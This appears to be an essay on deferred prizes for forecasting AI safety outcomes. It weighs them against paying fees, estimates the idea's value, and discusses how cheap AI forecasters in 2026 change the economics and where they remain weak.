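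The founders tried for about two years to start something like this. Some people with money to distribute were interested, but FTX's collapse removed much of the available money, and afterwards the founders could find no funder willing to make the later payments. That was partly bad luck, but later funders also have a weak motive to pay. The work is already done, so paying for it encourages new work only if people expect someone to do the same again. A funder who pays after humanity has safely passed the arrival of AGI may have no further safety work to encourage.

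In an online debate about whether future civilisations will reward past efforts, a pessimist argued that societies usually repay their benefactors with honours instead of money. Great scientists get statues, Thomas Jefferson died in debt, and reparations go to victims of injustice, not to people who prevented it. These examples came from a list drafted by the AI model Claude. Another participant replied that states have long given victorious generals wealth and titles. Optimists argued that a civilisation with advanced AI could easily afford enormous rewards, and they expected wiser decision-makers to see that people work harder when they can count on a reward later. One optimist thought that, if things go well, there is about a 70 percent chance that future civilisations will spend a decent amount on rewarding past efforts.

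Critics reasonably replied that even if future people reason that way, a reward motivates someone today only if they can predict roughly what it will be for and how large it will be. One sceptic offered to sell shares in his future prizes to anyone who thought they would total at least 1 percent of the value of his work, but he feared that nobody would buy because people had much better uses for their money now.

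A forecasting prize would rest on a contract, unlike most of the historical examples, which are gifts that nobody had promised. The benefits that the US government promised to returning soldiers under the GI Bill are a closer precedent. The pessimist accepted that employees can rely on a bonus because an employer who breaks its word loses its reputation. After AGI, a sponsor might have no future forecasters to impress, so a legal obligation would matter more than the sponsor's reputation.

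### Paying a fee instead

A $1,000 fee paid today costs the sponsor $1,000 and is worth $1,000 to the forecaster. A ten-year reward worth the same to the forecaster costs the sponsor $1,592, even when both agree on the chance of payment. But the forecaster earns the fee whether or not they work carefully.

A sponsor who pays for accuracy can also spend most of the money on something other than effort. In the earlier example, a day of research moves a forecaster from 50 to 70 percent. To make that day worth $500, a sponsor who pays immediately and with certainty must offer $12,500 minus $12,500 times the Brier score. A forecaster who does the research then expects $9,875, but one who skips it and reports 50 percent gets $9,375. The sponsor could pay only for improvement over 50 percent, as a market maker does, at an average cost of $500. But a forecaster who reported 70 percent would then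 owe $3,000 if the event did not happen. In the ten-year example, the $12,500 would have to rise to about $162,000, and the possible debt would be nearly $39,000.

The sponsor could instead hire experts for $500 to $1,000 each, at the $100 an hour that Karger and colleagues offered economists. It would have to rely on their professional pride and their wish for more work, but it could read their reasoning, ask questions and stop hiring people who were careless. It could also choose people with good records on questions that have already resolved. If the sponsor also wants payment to depend on the answers, peer scoring costs less than a deferred prize but has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

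In 2019, Gooen and the main critic of post-AGI judging each estimated the idea's value. Gooen gave it a 2 percent chance of being considered useful in ten years and, in that case, was 90 percent confident that its value would be between $10,000 and $20 million. The critic saw a less than 4 percent chance that a prize system with all judging deferred until AGI would add more than $1 million of value compared with paying smart people for their best opinions.

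These estimates are closer than they look. If Gooen's range is lognormal, its median is about $450,000, and an idea that is useful at all has a 36 percent chance of being worth more than $1 million. The overall chance of exceeding $1 million is therefore about 0.7 percent, well within the critic's limit. Gooen estimated the idea's total value, while the critic considered only its advantage over paying for opinions, so Gooen's figure should be even lower on the critic's measure.

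The same curve has a mean of about $6.4 million because a few very large values pull it up. Multiplying that by the 2 percent chance values the idea at about $130,000, but roughly three-quarters of this comes from values above $20 million, the top of Gooen's range. Using the median instead gives only $9,000. Both figures are consistent with Gooen's conclusion that the idea was worth trying in a small way, if the trial costs a few thousand dollars. Neither supports setting aside a large prize fund for ten years when the sponsor could hire forecasters now.

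### When a forecast costs eight dollars

AI has since made forecasting research faster and cheaper. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take the forecaster a week. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7 percent chance after five minutes, cited 212 sources, and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. Updating an earlier forecast can cost even less. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), GPT-5.5 cost $5.85 per forecast when it started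 afresh each time and $3.90 when it could consult its earlier notes.

AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, which is far too little to distinguish from luck. The lead had been about 20 points in spring 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, though the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the summer's Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

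Buying more forecasts helps less than their low price suggests. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals, much worse than the ten best bots alone. A sponsor still has to know which bots are good, and contests are a cheap way to find out. Metaculus (2026) offers $50,000 for a season of 300 to 500 questions, or $100 to $167 per question, and $1,000 for smaller contests of about 60 questions, which it writes and judges automatically.

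A cheap forecast also needs a smaller reward. If a promised dollar is worth 8 cents today, a deferred reward must be about $6,500 to cover $500 of human research, but only about $100 to cover an $8 AI forecast. If the sponsor pays the $8 itself, it doesn't have to compensate anyone for the wait, and the AI system has no winnings to lose if humanity goes extinct. Alexander adds that because AI systems are not after the sponsor's money, people can ask what they really want to know, including causal questions that no contract could settle.

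Skilled forecasters may also be able to earn more by trading on prediction markets. Human participants in the summer's Metaculus Cup shared $5,000, while Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such profits will shrink as more people use similar systems, but for now a deferred prize has to compete with markets that pay within weeks.

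AI forecasters' ability, however, is least proven on deferred questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which Alexander published in 2026 after talking to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, lists four open problems: conditional questions, causal questions, AI progress and the long term. A question about whether a safety method will have worked ten years after AGI involves all four. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In summer 2026, the best human forecasters and the best AI systems gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September. Telling a system to assume that AI will advance quickly does not help much, because the system raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what follows from the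 assumption.

Low prices could help with causal questions. Alexander describes splitting such a question into many conditional ones, so that the comparison accounts for everything else that might affect the result. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which would cost about $8,200 at $8 each. No human team could answer that many carefully for that amount. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test how good such answers are. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. They can't do this with a real safety method.

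Training is harder to fix with money. Developers improve their systems by giving them old news and checking their forecasts against what happened next, but deferred questions have no outcomes to check yet. A system may be cheap to run, work without breaks and need no prize money, but still use methods learned in training that work only when the future resembles the past.

An $8 forecast is also limited to public evidence. An AI company employee who has seen unpublished test results may know something that no search would find. As AI takes over the ordinary research, a sponsor's remaining prize money is probably best spent on such employees, if their companies allow them to take part.
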